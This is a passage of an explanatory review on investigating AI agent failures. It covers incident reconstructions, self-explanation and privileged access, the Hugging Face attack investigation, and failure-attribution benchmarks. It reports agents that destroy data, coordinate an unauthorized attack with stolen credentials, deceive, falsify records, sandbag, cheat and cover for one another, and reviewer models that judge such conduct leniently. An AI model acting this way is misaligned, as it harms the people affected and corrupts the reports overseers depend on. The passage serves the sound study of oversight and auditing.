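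Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tried to get around this by rebuilding incidents offline from public reports. They treated each report as a claim that some hazard caused the harm, and built two environments that differed only in that hazard. For example, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a company's live database in 2025 because, according to the report, development work and the live site shared that database. In the rebuilt incident, running the software's tests wipes the live data, while in the control the tests use a temporary database. Across 108 reconstructions of 96 incidents, five recent models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and at most 1% of runs without it.

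We learn little from the low rate in the controls, because the researchers designed them so that no behavior, however reckless, could cause the harm. We learn more from how often agents run into the hazard when it is present. That rate shows that the reported cause can produce the failure in the tested models, but it can't show that this cause produced the original failure, and it doesn't explain why an agent went ahead.

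In another experiment that bears on that last question, they added a warning after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence. Harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm between 83% and 98%, so the warning didn't work just by interrupting the agent. A note that stated the fact without its consequence also left most of the harm. Apparently the agents needed to be told the danger explicitly, not just that two systems shared a database.

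In 51 of the 108 reconstructions, none of the five models caused harm at first. Other models then read the transcripts to diagnose whether the agents had avoided the mistake or the reconstruction was faulty, and the system acted on each diagnosis and ran the incident again. This reproduced the harm in 39 cases. Using an older or weaker model was enough in 23 of them, and the other 16 needed changes such as allowing more turns or adding a missing product detail. The process could take several rounds, so 39 out of 51 isn't the accuracy of a single diagnosis. It does show that a fallible explanation can be useful when a rerun can test it.

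### Whether "confused" is too easy a verdict

A reader of Singh and colleagues' post quoted an objection from Claude Opus 4.6 that every investigation in the post had ended with something less alarming than the behavior first suggested. Current models may rarely scheme, which would produce this record, but so could methods that explain real scheming away. Nobody can tell whether the methods would detect scheming without trying them on a confirmed case.

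"Benign" also covers a wide range of behavior. In one of the ten published cases, Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions because its drive to complete the user's task outweighed its concern about the risks. In another, Gemini models recognized a test for a particular misaligned action and took that action on purpose. Neither case is evidence of a plot against the developer, but someone whose files such a model had destroyed would not find the explanation very reassuring.

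Confusion is an especially convenient diagnosis because almost any prompt contains something ambiguous, and clarifying it often changes behavior. A model that behaves well after a clarification might have been confused before, or it might have understood all along and used the ambiguity as an excuse, which the clarification removed. The researchers expect a capable misaligned model to act where it has a plausible excuse. To tell which explanation is right, an investigator needs an edit that removes the confusion but leaves the temptation, as in the sandbagging case. The researchers have also proposed practicing on pairs of models that take the same bad action, one deliberately and the other by mistake.

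## Whether being the same model helps or biases the explainer

An investigator who can't rerun a failure can still choose which model reads the transcript. The model that failed is an obvious choice because it might have information about its own behavior that an outsider couldn't get from the text. But it might also judge its mistakes to be reasonable, because it would make them again.

### What identical weights can recover

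A model's internal states depend only on its weights and the text so far, so running the same model on the same text reproduces those states, apart from small rounding differences. Randomness in how the model chooses words doesn't prevent this, because the transcript records the words it chose.

Continuing a failed run by asking the model a question can recover something it never wrote down, such as a suspicion that the task was only a test.

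A sibling that reads the transcript as a quoted document doesn't get those states back, because other text comes before the transcript. It computes the states of a model reading about an agent instead. It might have a different advantage, which is that it could work out what it would do in the agent's place and, having the same weights, should often be right. This could reveal a tendency that all instances share, but not why one run went differently from the others.

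Missing text weakens the case for continuing the original run. Suppose an agent reasons at length, decides that a safety check is unnecessary and skips it. If the software drops that reasoning before the investigator's question arrives, the states computed over it are lost, and the model recomputes its states for the skipped check without it. Compaction can remove even more, because a summary replaces the actions too. The model then has little more information than a sibling would, although the text still appears to be its own history.

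Even a model with all its original states has to turn them into a correct answer, and experiments are needed to test whether models can do this.

### The test for privileged access

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, list privileged access among the field's core hypotheses. Researchers usually test it in these steps:

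1. Record how a target model behaves on thousands of prompts.
2. Train a copy of the target to predict this behavior.
3. Train a different model on exactly the same examples.
4. Compare the two models' predictions on new prompts.
5. Repeat the test with the models' roles reversed, in case one of them is simply better at prediction.

Both predictors learn from the same evidence, so if the copy still does better, it must be using something the examples don't contain. Without the training, the test might only measure how unfamiliar the questions are, because models are usually bad at such questions at first.

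Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran the version that later studies follow. They asked a model what the second character of its output would be if it had to complete a sentence such as "Near the summits of Mount". The model had to answer without a chain of thought. In a separate conversation, they recorded how it actually completed the sentence. If it wrote "Fuji", the correct answer was "u". They trained each predictor on 30,000 examples and tested it on kinds of prompts that were not in its training.

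| What the predictor had to say | Target model | Accuracy of the target itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A property of a short answer | Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| A property of a short answer | GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Whether a hint or a question like "Are you sure?" would sway the answer | Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

On the short answers, each model predicted its own behavior much better than the other model did. GPT-4o stopped getting better at predicting Llama after about 10,000 training examples, so more training didn't close the gap. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Without any new training in prediction, GPT-4o then predicted its new behavior with 35.4% accuracy and its old behavior with 21.7%. If it had been relying on memorized facts about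 its old behavior, its predictions wouldn't have changed along with its weights.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves by working out internally what they would write, then reading off the property they were asked about, such as the second character. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs. When asked to predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their own response, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. A model can't work out a whole review before it writes the first word, and an agent's run of a thousand actions is far longer.

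The last row of the table is the most relevant to explaining failures because it concerns what influences an answer. The model had no advantage over an outsider there. Later papers cite *Looking Inward* for opposite conclusions because they refer to different parts of it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* cites it in support of privileged self-knowledge, while Karvonen and colleagues cite it as having found no such knowledge in the case of hints.

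*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the objection that a model's advantage in predicting itself could come from differences between it and the model it is compared with, such as their training data, rather than from introspection. Llama may predict Llama well because both copies favor the same sentence endings. This objection is important for deciding whether models introspect, but less so for choosing which model reads a transcript, because another copy has the same habits and would make the same good guesses. But if shared habits are all that help, a closely related model should do about as well as an exact copy.

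### Close relatives as explainers

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found this in one of their experiments in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They took features of Llama-3.1-8B, which are patterns in its internal states, and trained several models to describe the kind of text that activates each one. A judge model graded how closely these descriptions matched reference descriptions.

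| Explainer | Grade out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, the previous version | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 |

The small relatives did as well as the model itself. The larger one scored only 63.9 until the researchers gave it some initial help translating the smaller model's states into its own. They conclude that an explainer does better the more its internal states resemble the target's, and that greater capability doesn't make up for a mismatch.

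In this experiment, the explainer received the internal pattern itself as input, which put a model that represents things differently at a disadvantage. An explainer reading a transcript doesn't have that problem, so another of the researchers' tasks, which used only text, is better evidence about transcripts. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer would change without it. Qwen, trained on its own behavior, was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same examples.

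This is a large advantage on a question that an investigator might ask. But the explainer and the target were no longer exactly the same model, because the explainer had been trained further while the target remained the original Qwen. Before that training, Qwen was exactly right only 8.9% of the time. It predicted a change in 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers would change. Investigators normally use models without any such training, so this result gives them little reason to expect the model that failed to explain the failure better than another model would.

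### No advantage on ordinary odd behavior

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test on varied behaviors, mostly from real conversations, that they had collected with CHIVE, their system for finding causes by editing prompts. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge whether a given edit would change a behavior. They trained one version of each model on 23,944 claims about itself and another on the same number of claims about the other model. On well over a thousand new claims about each model, neither model judged its own behavior better than the other model did. All four trained versions matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training.

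The setup was a fair test of privileged access, because the researchers presented each claim as a follow-up question in the model's own transcript. However, training changes the weights, so the model answering the question was not quite the one that had behaved oddly. The researchers therefore trained another version of Qwen with a penalty that kept its ordinary behavior almost unchanged, but its predictions were no better.

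Li and colleagues had found a clear advantage with nearly the same pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model may have to learn its target's general habits from the examples before private information can help, which takes longer when the behaviors are varied.

The length of the output may matter too. To predict its answer without a hint, a model only needs to simulate a one-letter answer to a short question. Binder's successful tasks were just as brief. In CHIVE, answers can run to a few hundred words, and the predictor must judge how often something would happen across many of them. If the advantage comes from self-simulation, it should shrink as outputs get longer, and an agent's long run would be close to the worst case. The studies differ in too many other ways to settle this, and even a short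 simulation can fail, as the "Are you sure?" result shows.

### Whether self-explanations are more informative

All of these tests required predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead compares written explanations from models with no special training. The researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same question. They measured how much each explanation improved other models' predictions of the original model's answers, using a metric called normalized simulatability gain.

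Self-explanations were better than the substitute explanations in all five model families, achieving 30% to 36% of the possible improvement compared with 28% to 33%. The difference ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5. For a model as predictable as GPT-5.2, 4.3 points is roughly one more correct prediction in every hundred.

Part of the advantage could come from private reasoning that the model had written and could consult when it explained itself. The Gemma models wrote no such reasoning, so their 1.7-point advantage is the best evidence that there is another source.

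The comparison may also make outsiders look worse than they are. The substitute explanations came from models explaining their own answers, which they may have reached for different reasons. An investigator would tell the outsider whose behavior it was explaining and could show it other examples of that behavior. Even without this help, the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

### Loyalty to an answer shown as one's own

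*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes an experiment on how authorship affects a model's judgment. Gemma 3 12B answered two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities, then received advice from a fictitious second language model and could change its answer. The researchers showed Gemma its first answer in some cases and replaced it with "xx" in others. They later repeated the experiment but told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size.

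| Who Gemma was told had given the first answer | Changed when the answer was visible | Changed when it was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma itself | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| A different model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

Gemma was more likely to keep an answer it was shown, but only if the answer was presented as its own. The effect remained when the adviser disagreed. Gemma then changed 39% of its answers when they were visible and 85% when they were hidden. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview were also more likely to keep a visible answer.

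Gemma wasn't just repeating its earlier answers. The researchers gave it an easier task, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. It changed 74.5% of the replacements, compared with 8.8% of its real answers. So a model may well admit its own obvious mistakes. The bias seems more likely to matter when the right answer is uncertain, as it usually is when someone asks why an agent failed.

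If this carries over to explanations, an explainer that continues the failed run has the most access to the original states but also the strongest reason to defend what it did. Kimi K2 Thinking's verdicts on its own cheating in the secret-number task fit this pattern. They were far more lenient in continued runs than from the outside. The continued runs may have described more accurately how things looked to Kimi at the time, but they were unreliable about whether it had cheated.

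Pasting the transcript into a new conversation as another agent's work should remove much of the model's bias toward its own work. The Gemma experiment didn't test the description "another instance of you", which might bring the bias back. DeepSeek R1 readily covered for a supposed previous instance of itself, which is a reason not to tell a reviewer that it is reading its own work.

Hiding which model wrote the transcript wouldn't prevent mistakes that come from the weights. Another instance of Gemma-3-27B reviewing the randomNum transcript, for example, would often misread the function in the same way and see no failure to explain.

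Arguing with the explainer isn't a dependable fix either. When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer, contrary advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as the adviser's stated reliability justified. An investigator who keeps pressing a model to admit fault may get an admission whether or not the model was at fault.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on a cybersecurity test used an unauthorized message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face. The investigation is the best-documented real case of a model reviewing the work of other instances of the same model. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (words or parts of words).

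Two million tokens of ordinary English is roughly 1.5 million words, which would take a person about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If the transcripts averaged that length, one person would need about 65 years of full-time work to read them all once, and the investigators had six days at OpenAI.

The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which directed other agents. This used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators then inspected a small number of excerpts themselves.

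Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators estimate that it accounted for about 5% of the agents involved, and it produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the largest batch they received. The rest came from an internal research model that OpenAI had since shut down, so the investigators couldn't question or rerun it and had to rely on reading its transcripts.

They describe three limits to their reliance on Sol:

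- **Undetected errors.** One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and it took the investigators some time to notice. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that it had confabulated. They expect that other errors remain.
- **Bias in what they were shown.** The analysis agents chose and summarized many of the episodes in the report, and the investigators couldn't always read enough of a transcript to check what had happened.
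- **Possible deception.** Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more inclined to cover for them. The investigators noticed no lies, but they aren't confident that they would have.

Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it replied that the first account may have made the behavior sound too concerning, because the agent had approval from the others on the message board and, for all it knew, from the repository's owner.

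A summary like this can accurately describe what the agent believed and still mislead readers about what it did. The investigators worry that their report may therefore be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception. They also think it may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, as you would expect if the reviewer had absorbed the agents' excitement.

The figures also depended on how Sol interpreted a question. In one search of the transcripts, at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their own records. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other kinds of cheating, gave about 50%. Sol found 96 transcripts with clear signs that records had actually been falsified, but it missed several others that the investigators came across.

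They could check some of the work against independent information. For example, OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 of the agents' actions, which they could compare with their reconstructed timeline. They had no similar check on the agents' motives, where Sol's bias in the agents' favor could most distort the explanation.

Better prompts reduced the problems somewhat. The investigators still believe that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of Sol's errors and written more useful reports. But they think an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible without AI help, because no human team could have covered this much material in the time available. They accepted less certainty than they would have had about a simpler incident because they could not otherwise have understood this one.

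### Shared weights or AI reviewers in general

The evidence doesn't show that Sol was lenient because it was reading about itself. Most of the transcripts came from the other model, and the investigators don't report whether Sol was more lenient toward its own. They also didn't compare Sol with a reviewer from another company. OpenAI developed both models and withheld some details of how it trained the internal one, so the other model may be too closely related to Sol to count as an outsider.

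A reviewer can also be lenient toward a system unrelated to it. When Raval and colleagues asked models to explain a statistical program's bad decisions, the models defended most of the decisions, although they had nothing in common with the program. A long transcript contains thousands of words in which an agent justifies its actions, and any model that reads them may start to describe events in the same terms.

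Separating the two explanations would require at least two reviewers and transcripts from both. Suppose people have carefully identified the malicious acts in transcripts from models A and B, and each model then reviews both sets. The figures below are invented.

| Reviewer | Malicious acts missed in A's transcripts | Malicious acts missed in B's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 35% |
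| Model B | 25% | 30% |

The effect of reviewing one's own model is the average miss rate on a model's own transcripts minus the average on the other model's:

(40 + 30) ÷ 2 − (35 + 25) ÷ 2 = 5 percentage points

This comparison cancels out differences in how strict the reviewers are and how hard the transcripts are to judge. In this example, A's miss rate averages 10 percentage points higher than B's, so the choice of reviewer matters more than whether the reviewer shares the author's weights. Someone who tested only model A on its own transcripts would see a 40% miss rate and might attribute all of it to self-bias.

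The researchers could also tell the reviewers the wrong author for half of the transcripts. If the extra leniency depended on the author they were told, removing the name would be enough to fix it. If it depended on which model actually wrote the transcript, the investigator would need to use a different model as the reviewer.

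## How well models find the step where an agent went wrong

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack couldn't measure how often GPT-5.6 Sol explained the agents' motives correctly, because they had no correct answers to check against. Researchers who study failure attribution can measure accuracy because their task is much narrower. The explainer only has to name the step where a run went wrong, and they compare its answer with a label. This is the most thoroughly measured part of explaining failures, although many of the labels are doubtful.

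### The decisive error

Most of this research concerns multi-agent systems, in which several model instances with different roles, such as planning or browsing the web, take turns on one task. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined what the explainer should look for. Imagine replacing the action at step t with a correct one, while keeping everything before it and letting the later steps adjust. If the run would then have succeeded, step t is a decisive error. A run may contain several, so the label is the earliest:

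t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t would turn failure into success

Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the explainer names exactly t*. Agent accuracy is the share in which it names the agent that acted at t*. Naming the agent is usually easier because a run has fewer agents than steps.

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, an agent called WebSurfer retrieved a domestic ranking with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, an agent called Assistant compared the rankings but put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the domestic top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. It therefore counted five shared films instead of six, and the team gave five as its answer at step 19.

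The decisive error is step 16. The table from step 12 was correct. Correcting step 19 would also have saved the run, but step 16 came earlier. An explainer that blamed another of Assistant's steps would be correct only about the agent.

The original error is often less noticeable than its consequences. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page. The agents spent the following steps trying to recover and making more mistakes. An explainer that looks for the worst-looking step will tend to pick one of those later steps.

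### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. The systems were trying to answer questions that required web searches and other tools. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, and their runs had at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a system designed by hand, and had up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labeling the errors.

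The researchers tried three ways of prompting GPT-4o to find them:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole transcript, then names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model says which half of the transcript contains the mistake, receives that half, and repeats this until one step is left.

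These are the average results over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the question in the prompt:

| Method | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

When GPT-4o read the whole transcript, it was better at identifying the agent at fault, but it named the right step less often than random guessing would. On the longest transcripts, all three methods found almost none of the labeled steps. The results were more useful in aggregate. Every method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often across Magentic-One's runs, which could help a developer decide what to improve first.

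### Results in late 2026

Newer methods score much higher, mainly by organizing the transcript before asking for an answer. In DeFA, a method from Deng and colleagues, a model maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then uses the map to trace the causes and effects of suspicious steps. With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA found the labeled step in 52.7% of the Who&When runs and the responsible agent in 72.3%.

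Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, start from the final answer and follow handoffs between agents, along with distinctive names and numbers, back to earlier steps. The explainer then reads those steps in detail and the rest in outline. They tested this on Who&When and on LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 much longer runs. The table shows step accuracy for GLM-5.3-Flash:

| Failed runs | Average number of steps | All at once | CoLFA |
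|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, systems built by an algorithm | 9 | 12.7% | 54.8% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 52 | 3.4% | 29.3% |
| LongRCA | 156 | 1.1% | 23.6% |

The explainer was given the correct answer to each question in Who&When but not in LongRCA, so length isn't the only difference between the rows. Still, 23.6% was the best result of any method tested on LongRCA. Counting any answer within five steps of the label as correct raised it only to 36.2%.

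The prompt affected the results far more than the strength of the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 with CoLFA reached 46.2% on all of Who&When, about the same as the weaker GLM-5.3-Flash. On the Magentic-One runs, Sonnet 5.5 found 3.4% of the labeled steps with the all-at-once prompt and 29.3% with A2P, another method that reads the whole transcript directly.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, had found a similar jump with GPT-4o. Its all-at-once accuracy on those runs rose from 6% to 24% when they numbered the steps in the transcript and added a short reminder of the human labelers' instructions. Some of the early failures may therefore have occurred because models miscounted steps or used a different definition of a mistake from the labelers'.

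Transcripts can also leave out information needed to find the faulty step. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the prompts and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that a developer couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of Who&When's failures from these transcripts. They collected 220 failures along with the agents' inputs and system details. An explainer that could search these fuller records found the labeled step in 30% of cases, compared with 17% when it saw only the outputs. When it could also rerun the system to check candidate steps, it found the labeled step in 33%.

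### Why the labels are in doubt

A decisive error is defined by what would have happened if it had been corrected. The people who labeled Who&When judged this by reading the transcripts and reasoning about them, as the AI explainers do, rather than by correcting the errors and rerunning the systems. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the cases again and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several attempts with different plans, and each attempt could have its own decisive error. In five, two agents shared the blame. In one of those runs, the agent in charge told WebSurfer to click a control that didn't exist, and WebSurfer clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. In seven cases, with some overlap, the reviewers found no clear error at the labeled step. GPT-5 agreed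 with 53% of the labels they considered certain and 7% of the uncertain ones.

Benchmarks also differ in which error they count as decisive. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent fails to catch it. Under Who&When's definition, the decisive error is the invention, because correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues label the failed check, because the system could still have recovered until then. So an explainer could understand the run perfectly and still be marked wrong on one of the benchmarks.

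*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) introduces MP-Bench, a benchmark that allows several valid answers. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to each of 289 failures. All three agreed on only 16% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56% were marked by only one expert. The explainer ranks the steps, and its score approaches 1 as the steps that most experts marked move to the top. On Magentic-One's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking.

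The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. That is partly right, since a benchmark that permits only one answer penalizes reasonable alternatives, but 0.44 is still far from agreement with the experts. The explainers' reasons also scored well, with Sonnet 4.5 averaging about 8 out of 10, but the grader, GPT-5.1, mainly compared them with the experts' own. This shows that models and experts find similar explanations plausible, but not whether those explanations are faithful, because the experts were also working from transcripts.

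Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that labeling a finished transcript isn't enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. In a collection of attacks on agents, about 85% of the successful attacks reached the agent through responses from outside services. About 85% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, so the high share among successful attacks doesn't show that this route is more dangerous. After adjusting for other differences, they found no clear effect of the route.

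Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that had to make certain changes to a database. For each failed run, they replayed the agent's changes and looked for the first one that made the correct result impossible to reach. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such a step. In the rest, the agent stopped before finishing and could still have succeeded if it had continued.

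By convention, the label for a failure of that kind is the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. A rule that always names the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on their data without reading anything. On the failures with a decisive step that replay could confirm, it fell to nearly chance. They recommend reporting how far an explainer beats the best rule of this sort:

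gain = explainer's step accuracy − accuracy of the best position rule

If always naming the last step is right 78% of the time, an explainer with 80% accuracy is only slightly better. The tested methods did no better than this kind of simple guess on runs where the agent gave up, though several published systems clearly beat it on other benchmarks.

### Testing an attribution by changing the run

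If a label may be wrong, an investigator can instead make the proposed correction and see what happens. DoVer, the system built by Ma and colleagues, splits a failed run into its separate attempts and has a model name a likely error in each. It then edits the plan or the message at that point, restores the system to its earlier state and runs it from there three times. GPT-4o proposed the errors and also powered the agents. On three sets of questions, the researchers tested 234 proposals:

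| Verdict | Result of the three reruns | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | At least two succeeded | 49 |
| Partially validated | At least two followed the edit and made clear progress, but fewer than two succeeded | 16 |
| Refuted | At least two followed the edit without clear progress | 46 |
| Inconclusive | Anything else | 123 |

The reruns refuted almost as many proposals as they validated. One refuted proposal blamed WebSurfer for failing to find a data file that it had already opened. When told to open the file, WebSurfer did, but the run still failed. Many results were inconclusive, largely because agents couldn't carry out the edit. In one case, WebSurfer had to jump to the bottom of a page but had no tool for doing so.

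A successful rerun is good evidence that the edit is a useful repair, but weaker evidence that the proposed step caused the failure. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each make the same failed run succeed. A clear new instruction might help an agent at whatever step it is added, and some reruns would succeed without any edit. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, a method called REFLECT controls for these possibilities by also rerunning the agent with an irrelevant message and with the repair at the wrong step.

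The restored system also has to match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved copies of a test environment whose tools failed at random, then restored each copy and compared what happened next with the original run. The restored copies always matched one another, but in one comparison they differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools failed, and restoring that position removed every difference. Final outcomes had been identical throughout, so checking only whether the task succeeded would have missed the problem.

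### Planted errors and the traces they leave

Researchers can also get reliable labels by causing the failures themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures with a known origin, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. Models do much better on these than on Who&When. With the all-at-once prompt, GLM-5.2 found 69.7% of the errors in a sample of 300 text-only runs, compared with 17.9% on Who&When. With DeFA, it found 80.3% of the errors in the same sample.

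Planted errors may be easier to find for reasons unrelated to understanding the failure. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that scores each step by the words in it, without seeing the task or comparing steps. It picked the planted error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text-based household games, and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another system. GPT-4.1, reading whole transcripts, found 59% of ALFAgent's errors.

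In one of those runs, the agent says that a book is ready to be placed before it has found one. A reader can only tell that this is wrong by checking an earlier step, where the agent looked for the book and didn't find it. The classifier identified the faulty step without checking the earlier one. It relied most on common words such as "already", "so" and "now".

ALFAgent's transcripts also contain a more obvious clue to where the error is. The agent recorded no reasoning after the planted error, so the error was the last step with reasoning in 310 of the 311 runs. Small Qwen models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, lost at most 9 points.

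So an explainer trained on a benchmark can get a nearly perfect score by learning how its creators made the failures. There is less reason to suspect this of a model that was only prompted. Xu and Gao also acknowledge that the classifier may have succeeded legitimately, because some planted errors are so blatant that a careful reader could spot them from one step. *BLADE* (2026) describes removing data that revealed the planted errors' locations before testing explainers on Who&When Pro, but this wouldn't remove clues in the wording.

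Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes planted errors with mistakes that agents made on their own. Xu and Gao compared a classifier that sees only the current turn with models that could read everything up to that point:

| Explainer | Natural errors found | Planted errors found | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-turn word classifier | 20% | 66% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 48% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55% | 64% | 61% |

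The classifier ties with GPT-4.1 overall only because about two-thirds of the errors are planted. The column for natural errors is the relevant one for investigating a real incident, though it covers just 55 failures. Task type may also explain part of the difference between the planted and natural results, since every coding failure in the set was planted.

### What the explainer's internal states contain

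A model's internal states may hold more information about a failure than its output does. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven small open models read Who&When transcripts and recorded the models' internal states at the end of each step. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to use those states to identify the step labeled as the mistake.

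The probes were right much more often than the models' own answers. On the shorter runs, Qwen 7B named the right step at most 14% of the time with any of three prompting methods, while a probe of its internal states was right 48% of the time. On the longer runs, the model was right at most 7% of the time and the probe 29%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

They also tried to close the gap. They looked for attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) that tended to focus on the labeled step. They then strengthened the connection between these heads and the ones that most influenced the model's answer. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on the shorter runs to 30% without further training.

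"Knows" may be too strong. The probe learned from the benchmark's labels, so it could have learned the labelers' habits, or regularities in where errors occur, as the classifiers in the audit did. The search that selected the attention heads also used the labels. A stronger test would compare the probe with a classifier trained the same way but given only each step's words and position.

This objection applies less to the method of Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, because it uses labels only to choose its settings. The method measures how unusual each step looks in a model's internal states, then passes some of that score back to the earlier steps that the model attended to. With Qwen3.5-9B, it found 34% of the errors in the long Who&When runs, compared with 22% for the best prompting method they tried on that model. This suggests that small models compute useful information that doesn't appear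 in their answers.

The gap could be narrower in larger models. When Zheng and colleagues prompted frontier models directly, GPT-5.6 Terra found 52% of the errors in the shorter runs and Claude Opus 4.8 found 39% in the longer ones. Both did better than every probe of the small models, although the test included few long runs.

In both studies, the internal states belonged to the model reading the transcript, so they can't show what led the original agent to take the step.

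### From the right step to the right reason

Who&When Pro also tests whether models can identify the kind of mistake the agent made, using 18 categories such as inventing information or calling a tool incorrectly. GLM-5.2 with DeFA named the right step in 80% of the runs but the right category in only 41%, and that was the best result Deng and colleagues obtained. Even the correct category doesn't explain what caused the mistake.

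In the film example, an explainer that answers "step 16" has found the place where Assistant misread the table. Assistant might have done this for any of several reasons:

- It slipped down a row while reading a long table.
- It relied on what it had learned in training, and expected a Hollywood film to be in the domestic top ten.
- The web page arrived as badly formatted text that blurred the line between tenth and eleventh place.

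The label fits all of these reasons, as in the invented case of the skipped tests, but each would need a different remedy. To tell them apart, an investigator could rerun step 16 many times with made-up film titles in the same positions. If Assistant then stopped making the mistake, its expectations about real films would be the likely cause. If the mistake persisted, the investigator could try a clean version of the table.

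Finding the step is still useful because it shows the investigator where to cut the transcript and begin such tests. It can also help without those tests. Deng and colleagues added DeFA's diagnoses to a system that writes advice for agents from their past failures, which raised the agents' accuracy on later tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points. A diagnosis could improve the advice without identifying why the agent made the mistake.

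## When the transcript's own reasoning misleads the investigator

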